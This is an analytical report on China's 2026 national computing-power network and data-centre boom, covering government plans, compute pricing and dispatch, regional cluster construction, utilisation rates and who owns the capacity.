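These few lines matter because the big internet companies own or rent much of the capacity that customers want most. But the lines only call for "guiding" (引导) these companies to share it. In an explanation published in China Electronics News, MIIT says the departments will carry out the plan through coordination, monitoring and sharing good practice. It mentions no penalty for companies that don't share their chips, and most companies would want to keep them during a shortage.

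### The draft $295 billion plan

A week after the departments signed that document, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC was still drafting a much more expensive plan. According to unnamed sources in *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026), China would spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, and state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. Constantin adds that the planners want to join the country's scattered sites into a single network by 2028.

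The $295 billion would pay for nearly 8 gigawatts of new capacity at Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt for sites in Inner Mongolia. That is about a third of the capacity SemiAnalysis counted nationwide in September 2026. The draft is therefore at least as much a plan to build new centres as to use existing ones.

Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that the number was not new, because officials had projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment in January 2025, when they presented guidelines for national data infrastructure. Trivium also calls the sum "peanuts". At 400 billion yuan a year, it is only about three times what Alibaba alone plans to spend.

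In July 2026 the NDRC forecast 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, most of it from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). This was a forecast of what others would spend, and it may well include the 2 trillion.

Beijing's control will depend partly on who pays for the data centres. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* reports that most of the money in the draft plan would come from very long-term government bonds and state investment funds. If the state pays for centres that its own carriers run, it can tell them which customers to serve, but it has much less say over a centre that Alibaba pays for.

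### One job from start to finish

A hypothetical start-up in Shanghai wants to adapt an AI model using 50 terabytes of its own data. It needs 256 similar chips for ten days, and a half-empty centre in Inner Mongolia has them.

Before a start-up can find a data centre through the network, the centre has to join a platform, get a code for its machines and connect its management software. In an Inner Mongolia pilot reported by the *Economic Observer*, conversion costs ran to tens of millions of yuan. Centres with few customers most need the network, but their owners may be the least able to afford this.

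Local rules can also restrict sharing. Under the Shanghai notice, only organisations established in the city can apply, and suppliers have to serve users there, in principle for more than a year. The Inner Mongolia centre would need a subsidiary or partner in Shanghai to take part.

The platform then has to match the job with suitable machines. MIIT's plan calls for common ways to measure, price and trade computing power, but in June 2026 an expert in *Economic Daily*'s *加快构建全国一体化算力网* (2026) still described the pricing system as needing improvement. If one centre charges per chip-hour and another per petaflop, the start-up can't easily compare their prices. The code doesn't show how often the machines break down, either. An owner may also list the same idle chips on several platforms, and some platforms will keep offering them after they are taken.

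Next the start-up sends its 50 terabytes of data, which takes more than four and a half days over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, or about 11 hours at 10 gigabits a second. China has built more than 70 transmission routes between computing hubs and key regions, according to Xinhua, but the start-up still has to pay for enough capacity on one of them.

Latency hardly matters for this job, but it limited what other work the network could send to western China. A project manager told Reuters in 2025 that many data centres there still exceeded the official limit of 20 milliseconds.

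Rules on data can stop the transfer. If the 50 terabytes were hospital or government records, the start-up might have to keep them in Shanghai, however fast the cable. The start-up would then have to remove the protected data or pay more for a data centre in the city.

Once the data arrives, the chips have to run the start-up's software. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* explains that centres with Nvidia chips use a software system called CUDA, while those with Huawei's Ascend chips use one called CANN. It suggests that MIIT may have to let customers choose their hardware, a choice Chen hoped to spare them.

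Chen's idea is realistic for customers who only want answers from a popular model, because a centre can adapt that model to its chips once and then use it to serve them all. But the start-up has its own training program, and if that was written for Nvidia chips, adapting it to Huawei's could take longer than the ten-day job itself.

MIIT also hopes that engineers will learn to train one model on 10,000 or even 100,000 chips of different makes. In ordinary training, every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next, so fast chips sit idle until slow ones finish unless engineers divide the work carefully.

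Splitting a training job across distant centres is even harder. With a model of 70 billion parameters, the centres might have to exchange about 140 gigabytes of updates after each step, which takes about 11 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. If the calculation itself takes 10 seconds, the chips sit idle more than half the time. Engineers can exchange updates less often to reduce this delay, but for now the network is much better suited to sending a whole job to one centre than to combining many small centres into a large one.

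Last comes payment. At the H100 rents of early 2025, the job would cost 800,000 yuan. The Inner Mongolia pilot had a 5% fee and an 8:2 split of revenue. If the platform takes its fee first and the owner of the machines gets the larger share of the rest, the money divides like this:

| | Yuan |
|---|---|
| Price paid by the start-up | 800,000 |
| Platform fee (5%) | 40,000 |
| Centre's share (80% of the rest) | 608,000 |
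| Partner's share (20% of the rest) | 152,000 |

The centre gets 76% of the price, and payment took two to three months in the pilot. If conversion cost 20 million yuan, the centre would need 33 jobs like this to recover it, before paying for electricity and staff. Those jobs would keep every chip in a 1,000-chip centre busy for about 84 days.

Owners receive three-quarters of the price when they sell through the network, which is worthwhile for chips that would otherwise stand idle. Direct customers pay full price, so owners will probably offer the network only what they can't sell themselves. Customers looking for the best chips would then find few on the network.

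### Tax, GDP and energy quotas

Even if the start-up and the data centre are both satisfied, their local governments may not be. China has no settled way to divide the tax revenue, GDP and energy quota between provinces when a customer in one uses machines in another.

The start-up's job would use about 90,000 kilowatt-hours, all of it in Inner Mongolia. If a platform company in Shanghai buys the computing power cheaply from the data centre and resells it at a profit, Shanghai gets part of the economic output and the tax, while Inner Mongolia has to account for all the energy. Such sales raise Inner Mongolia's energy use per unit of economic output, which is subject to a binding target.

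Shanghai's officials also have reason to resist, because if the start-up rents chips in the city, Shanghai keeps all the tax and output, and its own centres look busier.

When a company has branches in several provinces, China divides its corporate income tax among them based on each branch's revenue, wages and assets. That formula doesn't cover a job in which the customer, the platform and the data centre are separate companies. The central government could impose a new formula, but somebody would lose from it. Crediting all the tax to the data centre's location would give eastern cities more reason to keep their customers at home, while crediting it to the customer's city would leave the west with little besides the power use.

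### Seeing, allocating and stopping

The network could let Beijing see where computing capacity is and how busy it is, decide where work runs, and stop work that is already running. By late 2026, officials had made real progress only on the first of these three.

Yicai (第一财经) reports that the NDA's trial platform was monitoring 1,450 EFLOPS of AI compute at FP16 in August 2026, about two-thirds of MIIT's national total for June. A September headline in the overseas edition of *People's Daily* put the monitored share at over 60%. Zhang Xueliang, who runs a research institute at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told *Economic Daily* that the platform shows the location, load and utilisation of computing resources at a glance.

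If Zhang is right, the NDA has information that the 2025 survey may not have asked for. But it does not seem to have published a national utilisation rate from this data, so outsiders can't check how good the data is. The share also covers only capacity that officials know about, so it leaves out hidden smuggled chips.

Customers can already choose computing capacity through a marketplace on MIIT's platform, which has more than 10,000 registered business users, over 200 suppliers and more than 2,000 products. These figures count sign-ups and listings, so they don't show how many chip-hours customers bought. Hohhot's trading platform, which does report sales, had sold very little by August 2026.

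Some local operators also assign work themselves. Staff in Horinger, for example, use a platform that monitors and dispatches computing resources from several clouds. Nationwide dispatch is still only planned. In *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, *People's Posts and Telecommunications News* (2026), a newspaper under MIIT, announces that China has entered a stage of "full chain" dispatch but lists putting unified dispatch into practice among the next tasks. The second statement is more believable, because the ministry's newspaper has little reason to understate progress.

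Beijing is not known to have used the network to order a centre to take a particular job. It could probably give such an order to the state carriers. For other operators, the NDRC has said it will leave the decisive role to the market.

The evidence that anyone could use the network to stop computing work is weaker still. MIIT's 2025 plan provides for rules on how centres join, operate in and leave the network, and for emergency drills to keep the service running. It doesn't give any office the right to halt a customer's job. An operator that can start a job remotely can probably also cancel it, but only if the job came through its platform. It would have no such control over a company training a model in its own data centre.

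The government has cruder methods that don't require a computing network, such as ordering a company to stop or having its power cut off, but it would need to know which site to act against. MIIT's codes describe the machines and their owner but not the work being done. A load reading can show that 10,000 chips are busy, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

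## The 2026 rush to build large clusters

In 2026, local governments and their companies were building again, even though the NDRC had restricted new projects a year earlier and Xi had asked whether every province should be developing AI. Many of the early AI centres held a few hundred or a few thousand chips, but several of the new projects are planned to have about 100,000. Huxiu, citing the NDA, reports that more than 500 AI centres were in use in June 2026 and nearly 400 more were under construction or planned. It also reports that 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities name AI in their plans for 2026 to 2030.

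### What runs and what is only planned

Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, has an AI cluster of 100,000 cards built entirely with Chinese technology. The computer maker Sugon put it into service on 10 July and has started work on a second, as Mao and Liang (2026) report in *我国全国产十万卡AI超集群落成*. State television said the Zhengzhou cluster was fully loaded in its first week and handled more than 150,000 jobs a day, according to 新机发布台's *首个全国产10万卡AI超集群曙光8000投用* (2026), a post on the news site Sina.

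If all 100,000 cards were busy around the clock, those jobs averaged 16 card-hours each, so most must have been small. The figures are evidence of real demand, but only weak evidence that the cluster can train one very large model, which is the main reason to connect so many cards.

Qingyang, the remote hub city in Gansu, has grown fastest. Most of the figures below come from *Gansu Daily* (2026), *从“新赛道”跃向“主赛道”*. The October figure comes from An Zhipeng (2026), *庆阳数据中心集群算力规模突破30万P*.

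| Date | Qingyang's computing power (P) |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 5,000 |
| End of 2024 | 51,000 |
| End of 2025 | 114,000 |
| August 2026 | 215,000 |
| 20 October 2026 | 306,000 |
| Early December 2026 | Over 330,000 |

In January the provincial government expected the cluster to exceed 150,000 P in 2026 (Hu and Ma, 2026, *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects*). The city set a target of 300,000 P and now expects to pass 400,000 P by the end of the year.

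The increase between August and October is surprisingly large. Companies would have had to install the equivalent of 92,000 H100s in about two months, more than they had added in all of 2025. They may have had equipment waiting for new buildings to open, or officials may have started counting machines that were already there. Growth then slowed, and the city would need almost 70,000 P more in December to reach its new goal.

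Builders started work on 14 data-centre buildings in Qingyang in the first half of 2026, as An Zhipeng reports in *庆阳数据中心集群算力规模突破18万P* (2026). One of the new projects is the Western Intelligent Computing Centre, whose developer obtained the land on 8 May, according to Seetao's *Qingyang Western Intelligent Computing Center begins construction phase* (2026). In October Xinhua found more than 150 cranes, piling rigs and other machines on the site. Crews were working in shifts to reach 30,000 P by the end of the year, and were still building in early December.

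Two smaller places near the coast also have large projects. Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang that borders Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre. Chen gives its capacity as 15,000 P, which will double when the second phase is complete. In July 2026, Shatian, a town in Dongguan, announced a 100 billion yuan computing park on a barren island, to be finished by 2030. Jinan, the capital of Shandong, plans to pay for a cluster with bonds, and Yichang, on the Yangtze in Hubei, has joined the rush.

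| Place | Project | Latest known state | In a national cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhengzhou | 100,000 Chinese cards | Running since July 2026 | No |
| Jiashan | 30,000 P | Half open | Yes |
| Qingyang | Western Intelligent Computing Centre, 30,000 P | Under construction | Yes |
| Jinan | Bond-funded cluster | Planned | No |
| Shatian | 100 billion yuan park | Announced | No |

The last column matters because the NDRC said in November 2025 that new large centres would in principle have to be in the ten national clusters. Zhengzhou's builders may have started before then. Shatian's officials announced their park eight months later, so they evidently expected an exception or did not think the guideline would stop them.

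Totals that mix these stages can be misleading. Huxiu reports that Ulanqab has 12.5 gigawatts of capacity in operation or planned, ten times the 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025. The 12.5 gigawatts would be half the capacity that SemiAnalysis counts as built in all of China, so most of it must still be only planned.

### An admission ticket to the network

Local managers told the *Economic Observer* that owning capacity early is an admission ticket to the national network. A city that has already built a large cluster can offer it to customers elsewhere and ask for a formal role in the system. Cities that wait may lose the best roles to others.

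The central government wanted the network to find work for idle chips, but local officials can now use it to justify building centres that have no customers, by saying that the network will bring them. The network has moved little work between centres so far, so the chips may be out of date before those customers arrive.

Qingyang's experience may encourage other cities. The city has won approval as a node in the network and a place on the first national list of zero-carbon industrial parks. An Zhipeng says its top party and government leaders hold regular consultations on the work, a team that recruits investors reviews progress every week, and departments are held responsible for construction tasks. In August the city and a provincial finance company set up a 5 billion yuan fund for computing and related industries. But Qingyang has been a national hub since 2021, so it might have received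 the approval and the listing with fewer machines.

Some local companies also use computing power to attract other businesses. *从铁路基建“跨界”，山东这家国企把算力干到全国第一梯队* (Dazhong News, 2026) describes a state railway investor in Shandong that entered the industry in July 2024 and now offers cheap computing to AI start-ups that move to the province. The company owns more than 30,000 P of computing power, most of it in the national hubs outside Shandong, where electricity is cheaper.

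The railway company's executives say that 30,000 P costs about 10 billion yuan and that 100,000 P would cost more than 40 billion. Few private firms could borrow that much, but the railway group has assets of over 570 billion yuan and generous bank credit. Larger clusters may therefore keep out the property contractors of 2023 and favour state companies, whose lenders expect the government to support them. At the railway company's prices, Shatian's 100 billion yuan would buy 250,000 to 300,000 P, a little less than Qingyang already has.

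### Jinan's payback period

Jinan's bond-funded project would take 10.5 years to recover its cost from rent alone. Servers last about five years.

A hypothetical 1-billion-yuan project with the same payback period would earn about 95 million yuan a year. If its costs were divided as in ChinaTalk's model of a site with Huawei chips, the servers would cost 640 million yuan and the building and power equipment 360 million. After five years the owner would need to replace the servers but would have earned 476 million yuan, less than they cost.

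If the new servers cost only half as much, or 320 million yuan, the owner would have spent at least 1.32 billion yuan and earned 1 billion by the end of the 10.5 years. The building would still be useful, but the rent would not have paid for the machines inside it.

The rent for H100 servers near Beijing rose 48% between June and November 2026. The same increase in Jinan would shorten the payback period to about seven years, which is still longer than the servers last, and older chips usually earn less each year. Huxiu's *囤卡三年* (2026) gives five to eight years as the usual payback period for AI centres, so Jinan's forecast is poor even for an industry in which many owners lose money.

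The project could still make sense to the city if it attracted companies that paid taxes and hired people. It would need a great many of them, because the city has little experience of filling a cluster this big. Jinan had just over 8,600 P of AI compute in September 2026, according to *算力破1万P、数字生态全国第7！* (Dong, 2026). A cluster of 100,000 cards would provide more than three times that, even if each card were no faster than an A100.

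### Idle chips in 2026

The *Economic Observer* reported utilisation of about 30% at a computing park in Inner Mongolia, and under 20% for the park's mixed Chinese chips. The park has cheap power and is in one of the industry's most successful regions, so a good location was evidently not enough to ensure high utilisation.

Other figures from 2026 range from almost empty to almost full.

| Where | Figure | Who reported it |
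|---|---|---|
| New clusters of Chinese chips in smaller cities | 10–22% utilisation | Research firms cited by Huxiu |
| Many small and medium-sized centres | 20–30% utilisation | Huxiu |
| Leading computing platforms | 90–95% utilisation | Huxiu |
| Alibaba Cloud | Hardly a card idle | Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu |
| Qingyang | Over 90% utilisation | *Gansu Daily* |

The two figures at the bottom come from Alibaba, which wants investors to believe that its spending will pay off, and Qingyang, which wants more data centres. *Gansu Daily*'s numbers also raise a doubt about Qingyang. In August the newspaper wrote that the city's data centres processed 12 trillion tokens a day in 2025. In October it gave the same number as the current level, although the city's capacity had grown by 168% since the end of 2025. If both numbers were right, the new chips had not increased the number of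 tokens processed. But the October figure may have been old. It also would not include training, and *Gansu Daily* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax all train models there.

Operators' financial accounts are harder to embellish. Sinnet, a listed data-centre company, added 26,000 racks in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and lost about 759 million yuan. According to Huxiu, about 60% of its racks are in use. Hongbo, a printer of lottery tickets that moved into computing in 2022, saw its computing revenue fall by 91% in the first half of 2026, and its main computing subsidiary now owes more than it owns.

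### How vacancy and shortage coexist

SemiAnalysis attributes the contradiction to the industry's history. Everlyn and colleagues write that Chinese data centres were "built retail-first", meaning landlords rented space by the rack to many small customers. American developers had long built for a few very large tenants. When AI companies in China began looking for whole buildings with large power supplies, much of the existing space was unsuitable.

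A server with eight H100s needs as much power as four standard racks, so a hall designed for 1,000 standard racks could power only 250 of these servers, or 2,000 chips. Its cooling might not cope even with those. The landlord would have a mostly empty hall and could not serve an AI company that needed 10,000 chips in one place.

SemiAnalysis sells the database behind its report, so it benefits if readers think the market is important and badly understood. Its account is believable mainly because leases, rents and company spending support it.

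The best evidence that China's empty data centres don't meet large tenants' needs is that these tenants are leasing space in new ones that they have to wait for. In the first half of 2026, GDS and VNET, the two Chinese data-centre landlords listed in the US, signed orders for 1.3 gigawatts, about 5% of the country's existing capacity.

Some of the vacancy is also temporary. Sean (2026), in *GDS Q3 2026*, reports that a GDS hall takes 12 months to fill and that VNET has 330 megawatts not yet in use. If a landlord opened 400 megawatts a year at a steady pace and each hall filled evenly over 12 months, about 200 megawatts would be empty at any time, even if tenants had leased every hall in advance. Fast growth therefore raises the vacancy rate for a while. It also strains landlords' finances. GDS will build about 12 billion yuan of data centres in 2026 but pay only 8.5 billion, and its suppliers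 are waiting for the rest.

Rents for high-end and low-end servers have moved in opposite directions. The monthly rent for an H100 server in the region around Beijing rose from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 in November, according to 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). The article is on an investor website and recommends computing shares, but an increase that large is hard to explain without a shortage. Huxiu reports that one provider's monthly rent for a low-end node fell from 30,000 yuan to less than 6,000. This suggests that customers can't easily replace good chips with poor ones, because otherwise the shortage would have raised both rents.

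The cloud companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. According to SemiAnalysis, all three spent more cash than they brought in, which had never happened before. ByteDance probably spent more than any of them.

The same companies have taken customers from small centres. Huxiu estimates that the price of tokens has fallen by 84% since 2023, and that using a large company's model now costs about a tenth as much as renting cards. A small business that might have rented a server in 2024 therefore has little reason to rent one now. Its work still needs chips, but they are in Alibaba's or ByteDance's data centres, so a local centre can lose its last customers even while demand for computing is rising quickly.

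The timing of demand is another cause. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November that capacity is scarce at busy hours and idle at others, and that there is no peak and off-peak pricing to encourage customers to spread out their work. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* also reports his view that customers are in places short of power rather than where it is cheap.

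A simple average across centres gives small, idle ones the same weight as large, busy ones. If nine local centres with 1,000 cards each run 20% of the time and one cluster of 100,000 cards runs 95% of the time, the average across the ten centres is 27.5%, but 89% of all card-hours are in use. So Huxiu's claim that more than half of the country's centres stand empty could be true even if most of the country's chips were busy.

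### Mismatch or excess?

Many people in the industry conclude that China has a mismatch rather than an excess. Zheng said surplus and shortage "exist at the same time". In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) attributes the idle lower-tier capacity to incompatible software, poor coordination between suppliers and customers, and inadequate scheduling.

The rents and leases support this for the country as a whole, but the distinction may mean little to the owner of an idle centre. If nobody wants to rent its chips at a price that covers their running costs, they are surplus, even if another city is short of better ones. "Mismatch" also suggests that someone could match the idle chips with users. That is realistic when a centre has good chips but incompetent staff, or when users could run their work at night, but much less so when the chips are old,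 mixed and in groups too small for the customer.

The word can also help justify more building, because if the country is short of large clusters, any city can present its own as part of the solution. But more buildings do not increase the supply of advanced chips. Huxiu puts the 2026 output of SMIC's most advanced lines at about 2.6 million AI chips, against demand for more than 4.2 million Chinese AI chips. Even if the large technology companies bought none, the year's output would fill only 26 clusters of 100,000 cards. Cities that build the hall before securing chips may end up with more empty racks, or fill them with whatever cards they can find.

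Demand could also change before the new clusters open. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business said in November that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, which makes a sudden glut of good chips unlikely. But builders were just as confident about demand for training in 2023, and much of that demand had disappeared by the time their centres were ready.

### Who holds the usable capacity

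ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data-centre capacity, and the three state carriers own about a third, according to Everlyn and colleagues. These shares may overlap, because ByteDance could be renting some of its space from the carriers. The four companies together would own or occupy 33% of the total if ByteDance rented only from the carriers, and 53% if it rented nothing from them.

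Neither share is based on a count of AI chips. The carriers' buildings include many older sites for storage and ordinary web services, so their share of advanced AI capacity could be well below a third. ByteDance's share is probably higher than a fifth, because it runs the country's most popular chatbot and was Nvidia's largest Chinese customer in 2025.

A few large holders should be easier to see than thousands of local centres. Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and other evidence that VNET's site in Ulanqab, one of the biggest, held the equivalent of 123,000 H100s in October 2026, and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. The October figure is 5–6% of the official national total for June. An inspector could learn more about China's AI chips from one visit there than from visiting 100 centres with 1,000 cards each.

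Even so, Epoch AI says only that the chips are "possibly" ByteDance's. An outsider can see a building and estimate its power, but may not be able to tell who uses it if it is rented. Chinese officials can ask ByteDance for a list of the buildings it rents, but to check it they would have to compare the records of many landlords. GDS and VNET won barely a third of ByteDance's and Alibaba's orders between 2024 and 2026, and several of the other landlords have never published accounts.

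Large holders should also be easier to direct. Beijing appoints the carriers' chiefs, and the big internet companies obeyed the orders about Nvidia chips even when this hurt their business. A local centre is easier to close, but closing it would free few chips that anyone wants. But at least 47% of capacity belongs to neither group. Its owners include Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, which are also few and conspicuous, along with many less conspicuous private landlords and local state firms.

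### Do technology companies rely on state centres?

Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the biggest American cloud companies outspent the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. He suggests this may be partly because Chinese technology companies rely as much on state-backed data centres as on their own. If so, Beijing would have a powerful means of influencing them.

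Some evidence supports this. The Shandong railway company rents computing power to leading internet firms as well as to the carriers. Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026) reports that China Mobile runs a large centre in the Zhongwei cluster in Ningxia, where Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also have data operations. China Telecom, China Mobile and the state firm Energy China have all opened AI centres in Qingyang, where four leading AI start-ups train their models.

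This evidence does not show which company uses which building. Private landlords such as Chindata operate in Qingyang too, and ByteDance's best-known sites belong to private firms. The Shandong company's 30,000 P is only about 1.4% of the official national total for AI compute.

Renting buildings can explain only part of the difference in spending, because chips cost more than buildings. In ChinaTalk's model, servers make up 64% of the capital cost of an AI data centre. If the Chinese firms bought all their servers but rented all their buildings, while the American firms owned both, adding the cost of the rented buildings to the Chinese total would reduce the gap from eightfold to about fivefold.

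Rented chips could explain the rest of the gap only if Chinese companies rented a great many of them inside China. Xie put rented computing power at only 5% of total supply, though he expects it to reach 30% within three years. He did not define "rented", but on any ordinary definition 5% is far too little for the technology companies to depend on state centres as much as on their own. Export controls, the shortage of Chinese chips and the use of data centres abroad probably explain more of the gap. Ma's suggestion fits the start-ups better, since they cannot afford their own clusters.
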